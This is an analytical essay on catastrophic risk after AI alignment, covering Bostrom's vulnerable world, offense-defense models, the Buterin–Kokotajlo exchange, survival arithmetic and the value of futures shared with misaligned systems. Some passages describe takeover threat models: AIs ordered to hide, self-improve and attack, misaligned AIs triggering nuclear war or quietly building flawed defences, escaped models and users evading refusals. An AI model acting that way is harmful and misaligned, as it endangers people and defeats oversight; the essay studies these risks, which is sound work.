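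Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that at some level of technology the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop people from secretly breaking the law, and no authority can reliably solve global problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation Bostrom means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

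AI could make the world vulnerable without inventing a new weapon, by helping more people use existing ones. Suppose one person in ten million, or about 800 people worldwide, belongs to the apocalyptic residual. If one person in 100,000 has the skill and equipment for a devastating attack, and skill has nothing to do with motive, the expected number of people with both the motive and the means is 0.008. If AI raises the share of capable people to one in a hundred, that number rises to 8.

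### Could aligned systems destroy the world?

In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, the alignment researcher Seth Herd assumes that technical alignment succeeds. He expects the people who run AI projects to build systems that follow their orders, because they like power and prefer their own values to those of humanity as a whole. The first such system could in principle carry out a "pivotal act" that stops anyone else from building another. But if AI improves fairly slowly, the system would have to use ordinary means, such as hacking rival projects and then watching everybody. This could fail or lead to nuclear war, so the project's leaders may put it off while more people acquire self-improving systems.

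Herd compares this world to a one-round prisoner's dilemma with many players. Any owner can order an AI to hide, build automated factories, improve itself and attack when it is ready, and whoever does so first probably wins. Decent people hesitate to give such orders, so the worst owner is likely to move first. The result could be extinction or a permanent dictatorship, even though every AI is aligned.

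Herd accepts that nuclear deterrence has worked so far, but with only nine participants. If each owner has a 0.1 per cent chance of attacking in any year, the chance of getting through 50 years without an attack is 64 per cent with nine owners and less than 1 per cent with a hundred. He thinks a handful of superintelligences under a few governments might be survivable for a time, though not indefinitely unless they find better ways to cooperate.

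A reader objected that Herd's argument contradicts itself, because he considers a pivotal act difficult, yet a first attack that wins and keeps others from building rivals would be one. Herd replied that a pivotal act can be feasible but bloody, in which case decent leaders would postpone it and the worst leader would not. But the discussion changed his forecast, and he now expects the first groups that control such systems to attempt a pivotal act before the technology spreads, even if it is risky. He hopes they will declare a worldwide moratorium and enforce it with as little force as possible.

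Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, reaches a similar conclusion in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022). As Herd summarises him, Byrnes focuses on misaligned systems that attack early, before people have strengthened their networks and institutions, and especially on attempts to set off a full nuclear exchange. Such an attacker would need few weapons of its own, because governments already have nuclear arsenals. Herd finds this less likely than his own scenario, because he expects order-following systems to work mostly as intended and the first people who control them not to launch apocalyptic attacks.

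Eli Tyre argues in *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* that the case for striking first depends on which weapons exist. If defence is easier than attack, leaders can build defences instead. But an intelligent attacker will avoid any weapon that is easy to stop, so strong defences in some fields offer little reassurance. Barten and Martin call a version of this the "single domain theorem": if victory in one field is enough for a takeover, an attacker who wins there has defeated the entire defence.

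Suppose there are 20 such fields and the defenders have a 95 per cent chance of holding each one. If the chances are independent, they hold all 20 with a probability of only 36 per cent. That is probably too gloomy, since defenders who are strong enough to hold 19 fields are likely to hold the last one too. Nor does anyone know how many fields would be enough for a takeover on their own. Barten and Martin rate biology as strongly favourable to attackers at present and cybersecurity as moderately so, but they call their ratings speculative. (AI helped to write part of their post.)

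### Would the defenders find the danger first?

Optimists answer that an aligned superintelligence with a head start could expand industry on Earth and in space until any latecomer, even one with equally good technology, faced a vastly larger civilisation. That civilisation could protect itself against engineered diseases with physical barriers, detectors and sterilisation. It could find the flaws in its software before an attacker with fewer resources did, and build huge numbers of interceptors for every missile. If some technology allowed a tiny group to destroy everyone, the larger civilisation would probably discover it first and could enforce a ban.

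The size of the civilisation's research advantage over the rogues matters a great deal. Suppose that discovery depends only on effort and luck, and that the civilisation does 1,000 times as much research as all the rogues together. It then has a 1000/1001 chance of finding any particular dangerous technology first. But if there are 100 such technologies, the rogues still have about a 10 per cent chance of finding at least one of them first. With a millionfold advantage, that chance falls to 0.01 per cent.

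Finding a weapon first doesn't guarantee a defence against it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of AI that predicts how proteins behave. Even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone developed with a weaker one. Progress in a field may also reach a ceiling, leaving the leaders' models hardly better than anyone else's. Safety then depends on whether the technology favours attack or defence.

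The leaders would also need permission to grow. A system that obeys people can't cover the Solar System with factories if those people are too frightened to allow it, and many would be. Rival governments would also have reason to object, because growth on that scale could let its owner disarm them. The optimists' reply is most convincing for the decades after an intelligence explosion. It is weaker for the first months, when the leaders would have very clever systems but few new factories.

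### Does more investment favour defence?

Garfinkel and Dafoe give a different reason for hope, which doesn't require defenders to outspend attackers. In their simplest model of software, a system has N undiscovered flaws. An attacker with effort A finds A of them at random, and a defender with effort D independently finds and repairs D of them. As long as neither number exceeds N, the attacker can expect to end up with

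A × (N − D)/N

usable flaws. With 100 flaws and equal effort, the attacker gets 9 usable flaws when each side finds 10, and 25 when each side finds 50. The number then falls to 9 again when each side finds 90, and to zero when each finds all 100. Investment helps the attacker at first, because the two sides find different flaws, and later helps the defender, who runs out of flaws to miss. A rogue with a small budget does even worse. If it finds one flaw and the defender finds 99, it can expect only 0.01 usable flaws.

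Garfinkel and Dafoe get the same pattern from a model of invasions. Suppose a border has ten points, each with room for at most one unit of troops, and attackers need twice the defenders' strength to break through. If each side has one unit, the defender can spread it evenly to put a tenth of a unit at each point, but the attacker can send its whole unit to one point and get 0.8 units through. If each side has five units, the defender can put half a unit at each point, which is enough to stop the one unit that can attack there. They don't expect missile defence to follow this pattern, so it isn't a general law.

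The software model also assumes that the number of flaws stays fixed, whereas every update can add new ones. Defenders therefore have to find flaws faster than programmers create them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) emphasises that defenders also have to actually do this work. If D is zero, the attacker can use every flaw it finds. For example, a hospital that never updates its computers gets no protection from the tools a bank has bought.

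A newer model, in *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), suggests that a defender can weaken its own advantage by spending more. The relevant ratio is how much one more unit of attack raises insecurity, divided by how much one more unit of defence lowers it. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's software model, this ratio is (N − D)/A, which falls as the defender invests more. In the newer model it rises, because the defender's use of AI also increases what the attacker gains from further investment. More spending on AI defences is therefore reassuring only if those defences close gaps faster than they make attacks worthwhile.

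Biology may be the hardest field to defend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. Research on defences can also help attackers, since defence and attack draw on the same capabilities. More generally, *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that offensive uses of AI are often easier to develop and deploy than defensive ones, because exploiting one weakness takes less planning and coordination than protecting everything.

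A partial shift towards defence isn't always an improvement. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when offence has a moderate one, because they then need expensive arsenals to keep the peace and any war is large. When offence has a large advantage, wars are more likely but shorter and less destructive. Even a short war would be catastrophic, though, if a single attack could kill most people.

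### Buterin's answer to *AI 2027*

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the race ending of the AI 2027 scenario gives AI's powers to only one side. In that ending, misaligned AI kills humanity with a biological attack, even though the scenario has cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029. Buterin doubts that a world with such medicine would be so helpless against disease. If the strongest AI can cover the land with factories by 2030, he reasons, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters. He still expects a biological war to be extremely dangerous, but much less likely to kill everyone.

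Buterin prefers to "armor the sheep" rather than "hunt down all the wolves" (quoted in Kokotajlo, 2025, *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*). Hunting down every attacker requires a dominant power that watches everyone, and a powerful AI could take over the surveillance systems and use them to attack. Defences such as clean air and secure software would protect people from many attackers without anyone having to identify them. Buterin also wants individuals to have AI that runs on their own machines and acts in their interests. He admits that his argument gets stronger the longer superintelligence takes to arrive.

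Kokotajlo replies that societies sometimes have to go after the threat itself. They send police after murderers, for example, because giving everybody body armour wouldn't be feasible. He agrees that an aligned superintelligence with a technology company behind it could prepare countermeasures to any particular attack. But he fears that if the aligned side were six months behind, it would lose, perhaps to a strategy it had not thought of. He would be more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of the frontier. Even then, at least one of them would need an aligned system, and he expects the alignment tax (the extra time needed to align a system) to exceed three months.

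In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, the researcher Tom Davidson draws the opposite conclusion from the same six-month gap. He argues that a takeover needs physical infrastructure, and if that infrastructure takes years to spread, a defender six months behind still has time to respond. He thinks Buterin's argument should make people happier about a world in which one company solves alignment and the others don't.

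Another commenter, Abram Demski, objects that in *AI 2027* the best AIs all belong to one misaligned coalition. People would rely on those AIs to build the defences, and the AIs could quietly build bad ones. Davidson suggests asking human experts to list the best defences and checking for ideas that the AI left out. Kokotajlo doubts this would work, because experts disagree about priorities and an omission by the AI would prove little.

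Demski's objection is much weaker when the leading systems are aligned and only the latecomers are not. Kokotajlo thinks it may be acceptable for weaker AIs to be misaligned, as long as the most powerful ones at any given time are aligned. He still believes that attack generally beats defence where AI is involved, so he wants governments to control its development jointly.

### How much time would defenders have?

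Downloadable models lag the best closed ones by four months overall. On cybersecurity tasks, the UK AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months in July. So when a leading company first sees its model do something dangerous, it may have only about four months before anyone can download a similar model, and nobody can recall the copies after that.

A four-month lag is long enough to repair the most important software if its owners hurry, but far too short to put better air filters in every school and hospital. An intelligence explosion would speed up research much more than building work, so the lag gives the most protection where the defence is software or knowledge. Developers could lengthen the lag by publishing their weights later, or not at all.

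The lag doesn't apply to every rogue. A malicious user with an account at a leading company can use its newest public model on the day of release, and only has to get past the model's refusals and the company's monitoring. An escaped frontier model starts out level with the leaders and falls behind unless it finds enough computing power to keep improving. A late developer may be years behind, but it can shorten that lag by stealing the weights of a better model.

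### A risk that stays and a risk that fades

Suppose rogue actors have a constant 1 per cent chance each year of carrying out a fatal attack. The chance of surviving 100 years is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If defences improve, the yearly risk may fall. In the table, a falling risk stays constant within each period and halves at the start of the next.

| Yearly risk of a fatal attack | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of surviving for good |
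|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 37% | 0 |
| Always 0.1% | 90% | 0 |
| 1% at first, halving every decade | 82% | 82% |
| 1% at first, halving every 50 years | 47% | 37% |

A constant risk, however small, eventually proves fatal. At 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is 37 per cent, and the chance of surviving 10,000 is about 1 in 22,000. If the risk instead halves every decade, and the yearly risks in the first decade add up to 10 percentage points, the total over all time is only 20 points, 15 of them in the first 20 years.

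The risk also has to fall fast enough. Suppose it is 1 per cent a year in the first decade, half that in the second, a third of the original rate in the third, and so on. The chance of surviving is then 59 per cent after 1,000 years and 30 per cent after a million, and it keeps falling towards zero. For a good outcome to last, defences have to improve faster than that, or the world has to reach a state in which nobody can mount a fatal attack.

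These probabilities are invented, and the yearly risk could rise as more people acquire dangerous systems. But the comparison still shows why a few years of delay can be valuable. If the yearly risk halves every decade, a project that arrives 30 years after the start may pose an eighth of the yearly risk it would have posed at the start.

### What the remedies would cost

Four remedies come up again and again, and they work against different rogues.

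| Remedy | Most useful against | Least useful against | Cost in liberty | Effect on concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening, such as secure software and clean air | All rogues, in the fields it covers | Unforeseen forms of attack | Low | Small |
| Monitoring of computing power | Careless developers | Users of models already in circulation | Low at first, then rising | Inspectors can halt projects |
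| A ban enforced by the leaders | New projects | An AI already in hiding | High | Very large |
| Sharing the benefits | States and companies that fear being left behind | The apocalyptic residual | Almost none | Reduces it |

Hardening takes money and time but places few demands on ordinary people. Bostrom also describes targeted measures against biological risks, such as background checks for staff in some laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order. These restrict some researchers without putting whole populations under surveillance. Bostrom doesn't think such measures could deal with every black ball, since they only work against dangers that someone has foreseen.

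Monitoring can begin with large data centres, which are few and hard to hide, but it becomes more intrusive as algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, a dangerous model that takes 100,000 chips to train today will take about 1,200 in four years and about five in nine years. Inspectors would then have to search small offices and private homes, or accept that they can no longer prevent such training.

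Monitoring people instead of chips could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a surveillance system recognises 99 per cent of the 800 people in the apocalyptic residual and wrongly flags only one innocent person in a thousand. In a world of 8 billion people, it would flag about 8 million innocent people, and only about one in 10,000 of those flagged would be dangerous. Herd suggests that AIs might do the monitoring under strong encryption, so that people keep most of their privacy, but he doesn't know whether this is possible.

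A ban enforced by the leaders could stop careless projects before they finish, but preparing to enforce it can be dangerous. *Pivotal act intentions* warns that a team planning to shut down all other projects by force will feel pressure to act before its competitors can defend themselves, and so may do something rash. Kokotajlo would rather have governments enforce the rules jointly. He accepts that this would be one dominant authority, but only in roughly the sense that the UN Security Council is one.

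Sharing benefits makes a ban easier to accept, and Herd expresses the hope that the first leaders will offer other governments a share to win them over. They could share medicines, income and protection without sharing the models. Giving everyone access to the most capable systems would also spread power, but it would increase the number of potential malicious users. No offer will satisfy someone who wants to destroy civilisation, and an escaped AI will accept one only if a bargain could serve its goals.

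How much authority it is worth giving an enforcer depends on how quickly defences would improve without one. Suppose an enforcer would cut the yearly risk of extinction from an attack from 1 to 0.1 per cent but might become a permanent tyranny, and that tyranny is as bad as extinction. If the risk would otherwise stay at 1 per cent, the enforcer improves the odds of avoiding both outcomes over the next century unless its chance of becoming a tyranny exceeds 60 per cent. If better defences would halve the risk every decade without an enforcer, that limit falls to about 10 per cent.

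## How good is a future in which aligned systems hold only part of the resources?

Suppose no latecomer destroys the world, and a treaty permanently gives aligned systems a quarter of all resources and misaligned systems the rest. People who agree on every detail of this outcome could still disagree about whether it was a triumph or a disaster, because they have different views on how value depends on resources.

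A common scale makes their answers easier to compare. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) give extinction a value of 0 and the best future that humanity could realistically achieve a value of 1. They set the values in between by comparing futures with gambles. For example, a future is worth 0.25 if it is as good as a 25 per cent chance of that best future and a 75 per cent chance of extinction. A future worse than extinction has a negative value.

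### What a quarter is worth

The simplest assumptions are that value rises in proportion to resources and that what misaligned systems do with their share is neither good nor bad. If aligned systems hold a quarter of the resources, the future then has a quarter of its possible value. Anyone who accepts these assumptions should give up a guaranteed quarter for a 30 per cent chance of everything, even if the other 70 per cent is extinction.

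Someone else might think that a safe and rich Earth accounts for 95 per cent of possible value, and all of space for the other 5. If the treaty leaves Earth to an aligned system, as in Veld's scenario, the outcome is worth 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.25 ≈ 0.96. A lottery would then need a better than 96 per cent chance of success to be worth taking instead.

The misaligned systems might also do harm. Call the aligned share s, and suppose that each unit of resources in misaligned hands does h times as much harm as a unit in aligned hands does good. The total value is

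s − h(1 − s).

If aligned systems hold a quarter of the resources and h = 0.1, the total is 0.25 − 0.075 = 0.175. With h = 0.5 it is 0.25 − 0.375 = −0.125, which is worse than extinction. Good and harm cancel out when the aligned systems' share, s, equals h/(1 + h), which is about 9 per cent for h = 0.1, 33 per cent for h = 0.5 and 91 per cent for h = 10.

Because h is an average, it can be high even if the misaligned systems aren't cruel. If they use 1 per cent of their resources in a way that is 50 times as bad as the best use is good, and the other 99 per cent harmlessly, h is 0.5. They might run huge numbers of simulated workers without caring whether those workers suffer. But h could also be negative if misaligned systems or the minds they create have good lives.

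| Assumption | Aligned share 10% | 25% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rich Earth is worth 0.95, all of space 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Proportional, the rest a fifth as good (h = −0.2) | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Proportional, the rest worthless (h = 0) | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Proportional, the rest slightly harmful (h = 0.1) | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Proportional, the rest very harmful (h = 0.5) | −0.35 | −0.13 | 0.25 | 0.85 |

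Raising the aligned share from 25 to 50 per cent adds about 0.01 in the first row, 0.25 when the rest is worthless and 0.375 in the last row. So people who expect misaligned systems to do harm have the most reason to bargain for a larger aligned share.

### The views behind the numbers

Proportional value follows naturally from the total view in population ethics, which measures the value of a population by adding up everyone's wellbeing. If a second galaxy can hold as many happy people as the first, it doubles the total. Longtermists, who think the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions, often reason this way. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that humanity could affect 20 billion galaxies, so on this view an ideal civilisation confined to the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value.

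Supporters of this view must prefer a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, to the certainty of what Moorhouse and MacAskill call common-sense utopia. In that utopia, a hundred billion people live freely and happily, at peace and with almost no suffering, but never settle beyond the Solar System. Many people find it absurd to prefer the gamble, and anyone who puts survival and a decent life first would choose the utopia.

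A ceiling on value could justify that choice, with each additional galaxy adding less than the one before. A quarter of the galaxies could then be almost as good as all of them. Moorhouse and MacAskill find such views surprisingly hard to make work. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, which may contain vast numbers of other civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly. Over such a small range, the value humanity adds is again almost proportional to its resources. The ceiling therefore has to apply to the difference humanity makes.

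People who accept such a ceiling must decide how to combine good and bad. If they count the two separately, with a matching limit on each, a tiny amount of bad can greatly reduce the value of the whole future. If one happy planetary system is enough to get halfway to the limit for good, then one planetary system full of suffering gets halfway to the limit for bad, however many galaxies flourish elsewhere. If misaligned systems held three quarters of space, nobody could guarantee that there would be so little suffering.

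Alternatively, they could subtract the bad from the good first and apply the ceiling to what remains. A tiny change in the aligned share can then turn a nearly ideal future into one that is bad overall. If h = 0.5, an aligned share of 34 per cent leaves a surplus equal to 200 million galaxies of pure good, which is close to the ceiling, while a share of 33 per cent leaves a deficit of 100 million galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this sensitivity "scale tipping" and think it counts against such views, although these are the only views they examine on which a nearly ideal future is easy to reach.

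Writers who prioritise preventing extreme suffering worry that h could be far above 1, because the worst experiences may be much worse than the best are good. If h = 10, an aligned share of 25 per cent gives a value of −7.25. Reducing h to 9 would add 0.75, while raising the aligned share to 30 per cent would add 0.55. They therefore care a great deal about what misaligned systems do with their resources, and about threats and wars between powerful agents.

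Someone who is unsure could average the answers. If they are equally confident in the Earth-first view, proportional value with a worthless remainder, and proportional value with h = 0.5, a quarter share is worth (0.96 + 0.25 − 0.125)/3 ≈ 0.36. But this assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future is equally large on all three views. If it is 100 times as large on the two proportional views, the average falls to about 0.07. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the more plausible ways of comparing moral views give extra weight to views that put no ceiling on value, though they draw no firm conclusion.

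### Why an aligned share can go to waste

So far we have counted the aligned quarter as entirely good, which is optimistic. An aligned system does what its principals intend, and they may be a few executives, a dictator, or a public that has never thought about how to use a galaxy's resources.

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI and economics, expects people to use aligned AI mainly to increase their own consumption. In 2019 only 3.1 per cent of the median American household's spending went to charity and voluntary gifts, even though these households are many times richer than their ancestors. Barnett doesn't think selfish spending is bad in itself, since it makes people happy, but he worries about spending that harms others. Most people eat meat, including many who say they dislike causing animals to suffer, and the owners of digital minds might behave the same way on a far larger scale.

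One reply is that the rich could satisfy their selfish wants with a small part of their wealth, so even a weak wish to do good might decide how they use the rest. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) accepts that this would probably raise the share of resources that people use altruistically, but doubts that they would use most resources this way. The world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that income. Some selfish wants may also have no natural limit. People could want to live twice as long, collect galaxies for the sake of owning them, or build bigger monuments than their rivals.

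A well-meaning public could also make serious mistakes. If it treats digital minds as ordinary software, they may have much worse lives than they could have had. But if it gives them full voting rights, they may multiply until they outvote humans on everything, which anyone who thinks human values are special would consider a terrible loss. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude from such cases that often no option is safe on every reasonable moral view.

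Superintelligent advisers could correct people's errors of fact and logic. But politicians today choose advisers who share their outlook, and the owners of an aligned system could do the same. They might also reject conclusions they would accept after much longer reflection. Forethought compares persuading them to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC.

### How easy is it to miss most of the value?

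*No Easy Eutopia* and *Convergence and Compromise* are part of *Better Futures*, a series that Forethought published in August 2025. In his announcement, *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill says the series' main claim is that even if we survive, we will probably get only a small fraction of the value we could have had.

If that is right, we can gain more by improving the futures in which we survive than by making survival more likely. Suppose the chance of survival is 80 per cent and a future in which we survive is worth 0.1 on average. The expected value is then 0.08. Removing every threat to survival would raise it to 0.1, while doubling the value of surviving futures would raise it to 0.16. The same arithmetic applies to a share of resources. If aligned systems hold a quarter of the resources but get only a tenth of the possible value from them, the result is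 0.025. Gaining all the resources would raise it to 0.1, but getting half the possible value from their original share would raise it to 0.125.

Moorhouse and MacAskill offer a simple model of why good use might be rare. They treat the value of a future as the product of several independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future has a value of about 0.03, and a future better than three quarters of the others has a value of 0.034. A future that scores 0.9 on every factor has a value of 0.59. If one of those scores drops to 0.1, the value drops to 0.07, although the average score is still 0.74.

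History gives them some support. Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or other grave wrongs, which often even the victims didn't see as wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill also note that religious believers, environmentalists, socialists and supporters of open borders all think today's world is failing badly, for different reasons.

People might still find the narrow target if reflection led them all to the same moral view. Forethought disagrees with the many readers of its drafts who thought that even a dictator, given enough time and good advice, would work out what was valuable and pursue it. If there are objective moral truths, they may strike most people as alien and fail to motivate them. If there are none, people who start from different values have little reason to reach the same view. Even two people who conclude that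 only pleasure matters could disagree about which of countless possible experiences to fill the universe with. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if we survive, below 1 per cent of what it could be, and now puts it at 5 to 10 per cent.

Critics object that the multiplication model rules out negative values, although a civilisation that spread suffering across the galaxies would be worse than none. They also object that the result depends heavily on how many factors one counts. With a hundred factors, the average future would be worth less than a trillionth of a trillionth of the maximum, which reflects the model more than the world. And people who reject proportional value can accept most of the list of possible mistakes but deny that any one of them would ruin the future.

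Another criticism is that nobody knows how to make the distant future better in the way the essays recommend. Forethought concedes that "if the argument falls down, it falls down here", but answers that AI safety work also looked hopeless a decade ago and became practical once people tried. One reader was unconvinced and asked whether that work had made anyone safer.

### What trade could recover

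Forethought's main hope is moral trade, in which people with different values make deals that each side thinks improve the world. Suppose one group wants a common-sense utopia and another wants as many happy lives as possible. The first could take the Milky Way and the second all the other galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they wanted.

Trade could also improve what happens in the misaligned three quarters. Suppose a misaligned system wants to do as much mathematics as possible, and using minds that enjoy their work would reduce its output by 1 per cent. The aligned side could give it 1.5 per cent of all resources in return for using such minds, twice what the system would lose by the change. If resources used this way are worth a fifth as much as resources in aligned hands, total value would rise from 0.25 to 0.235 + 0.2 × 0.765 ≈ 0.39. The gain can be larger where misaligned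 systems do harm. With h = 0.5, transferring 2.5 per cent of all resources to end the harm would raise the total from −0.125 to 0.225.

Compromise can help even parties whose aims seem directly opposed. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* describes animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering of wild animals, and deep ecologists, who want to preserve nature. If they fought with equal chances of complete victory, each side could expect 50 points out of 100. They could instead agree to remove 60 per cent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least. Each side might then be guaranteed about 60 points.

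Such bargains are easiest between parties that want different kinds of things. In Forethought's example, two believers who worship different gods have little to offer each other, because no single act of worship serves both. Either could still strike a deal with an environmentalist. Two systems that each want every galaxy for a very specific use would have the same problem as the believers. A majority could also forbid what a minority values most. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* compares this to current bans on MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which a hedonist might see as bans on the best experiences that money can buy.

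### Threats and the value they destroy

A system has an incentive to do harm if others will pay it to stop. In an example from *Convergence and Compromise*, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice can threaten to mistreat a large number of them unless Bob pays her. Whether or not he pays, Bob will probably think the world would have been better without Alice. Similarly, a misaligned system with no interest in suffering might create it because the aligned side wants to prevent it.

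If the aligned side refuses to pay, the other system may carry out its threat so that others will believe the next one. Suppose that 1 per cent of all resources goes to carrying out threats, and that this use is 50 times as bad as the best use is good. The loss is 0.5, which turns a quarter share worth 0.25 into a future worth −0.25. By comparison, a war that destroyed a fifth of all resources and left the shares unchanged would reduce 0.25 only to 0.20. (This counts resources alone and leaves out the people who would die.)

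Threats also do harm when nobody carries them out. People with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could give up resources again and again and gradually lose most of their share. An enforcer like Consensus-1 could ban threats, but Forethought isn't sure that every party would agree to a ban, since some would expect to profit from making threats. Researchers have published little on the problem, partly because they fear that spreading knowledge of it would make threats more likely.

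If even a small but meaningful share of resources goes to carrying out threats, Forethought expects a mostly great future only on the few moral views that cap value, subtract bad from good before applying the cap, and don't give bad things much extra weight. If the parties can prevent threats, trade could make the future mostly great on nearly every view with a cap. On proportional views, most of the value would probably still be lost.

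### Living under law with misaligned systems

Barnett is less worried about who holds the other three quarters. He distinguishes an AI that shares someone's values from an AI that works for that person because both sides benefit. A system that wanted only paperclips could take a job, do it well and spend its wages on paperclips. People deal with most strangers this way too. A restaurant cook and the customers exchange meals for money without sharing each other's goals. Barnett argues that if AIs could own property and sign contracts, humans could live comfortably on investments and welfare payments.

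The main objection is that humans would have no power to uphold the law that protects them, because AIs would run the courts, the police and the factories. Critics point to farm animals, which live among people who are far more powerful and don't need their consent. Barnett replies that animals can't make agreements and have never been part of our legal system, and instead compares humans to small countries. These countries keep their property even though they are weak, but they also have allies.

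Barnett also distinguishes theft by a single AI, which the law would punish, from confiscation by all AIs, which would need a collective decision. He expects AIs' fear of being robbed once they are obsolete to deter confiscation. That fear protects humans only if AIs can't write laws that protect their own property but not humans'.

His proposal looks more plausible if some systems are aligned, because the law would then have enforcers that cared about people for their own sake. Aligned systems with a quarter of all resources might be able to make robbing humans less worthwhile than trading with them, even if that share were far too small to control what misaligned systems did elsewhere.

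Even if the law held, people would disagree about how good the result was. The *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse* contrasts a "humanity forever" view, on which a future run by AI successors might lack what we care about even if it contained nothing cruel, with a "worthy successor" view. Supporters of the latter think great futures must be radically different from humanity today, perhaps including who lives in them. The three quarters of resources held by misaligned systems would be worth nothing on the first view, but could be worth a good deal on the second if those systems have rich lives of their own and haven't filled space with machinery that feels nothing.

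### Do several powers protect against tyranny?

In the student dissertation *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) argues that humans are safer with several ruling AIs than with one. A single AI could exterminate humanity whenever it chose. If there were several, one might stop another from doing so because it expected its rival to gain more from human extinction than it would itself. This protection disappears if the AIs can agree to divide the gains, as they do in the race ending of *AI 2027*.

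The case is similar for human rulers with aligned systems. Suppose each power has a 40 per cent chance of becoming a tyranny. If one power rules everything, there is a 40 per cent chance that everyone lives under tyranny. If four independent powers each rule a quarter of the world, the chance that everyone lives under tyranny falls to 2.6 per cent, but the chance that at least one power is a tyranny rises to 87 per cent. On average, 40 per cent of people live under tyranny in both cases. Having several powers therefore makes the worst outcome much less likely, but it reduces the average share of people under tyranny only if people can leave or the free powers can press the others to change.

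Several competing powers can still be controlled by very few people. Forethought warns that in that case the right moral view may have no supporters among those in power, and then nobody will trade on its behalf. If one person in a thousand holds that view and rulers are a random sample, the chance that at least one ruler holds it is 0.1 per cent with one ruler, 0.5 per cent with five and 63 per cent with a thousand.

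Sharing power widely could also make selfish people behave better. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* discusses things that everyone values a little, such as a universe without cruelty, but that nobody would fund alone. For example, a million people might each have one unit of resources, worth 1 to its owner if spent selfishly and 0.001 to every person if spent on the common good. Acting alone, each person would spend it selfishly. But if all of them sign a binding agreement to fund the common good, each gets 1,000 instead of 1. A dictator who owned all million units would spend them selfishly, because funding the common good would give him 1,000 instead of a million. Five rulers with equal shares would do the same, since each would get 1,000 instead of 200,000. With these numbers, the agreement is attractive only if more than a thousand people share the resources equally.

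By this measure, five companies that each answer to one person are hardly better than a single ruler, and one democratic world government could do better than either. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries and keeping the best AI available to many parties. These steps would have to be taken early, because people who already control a superintelligence have little reason to give up their power.
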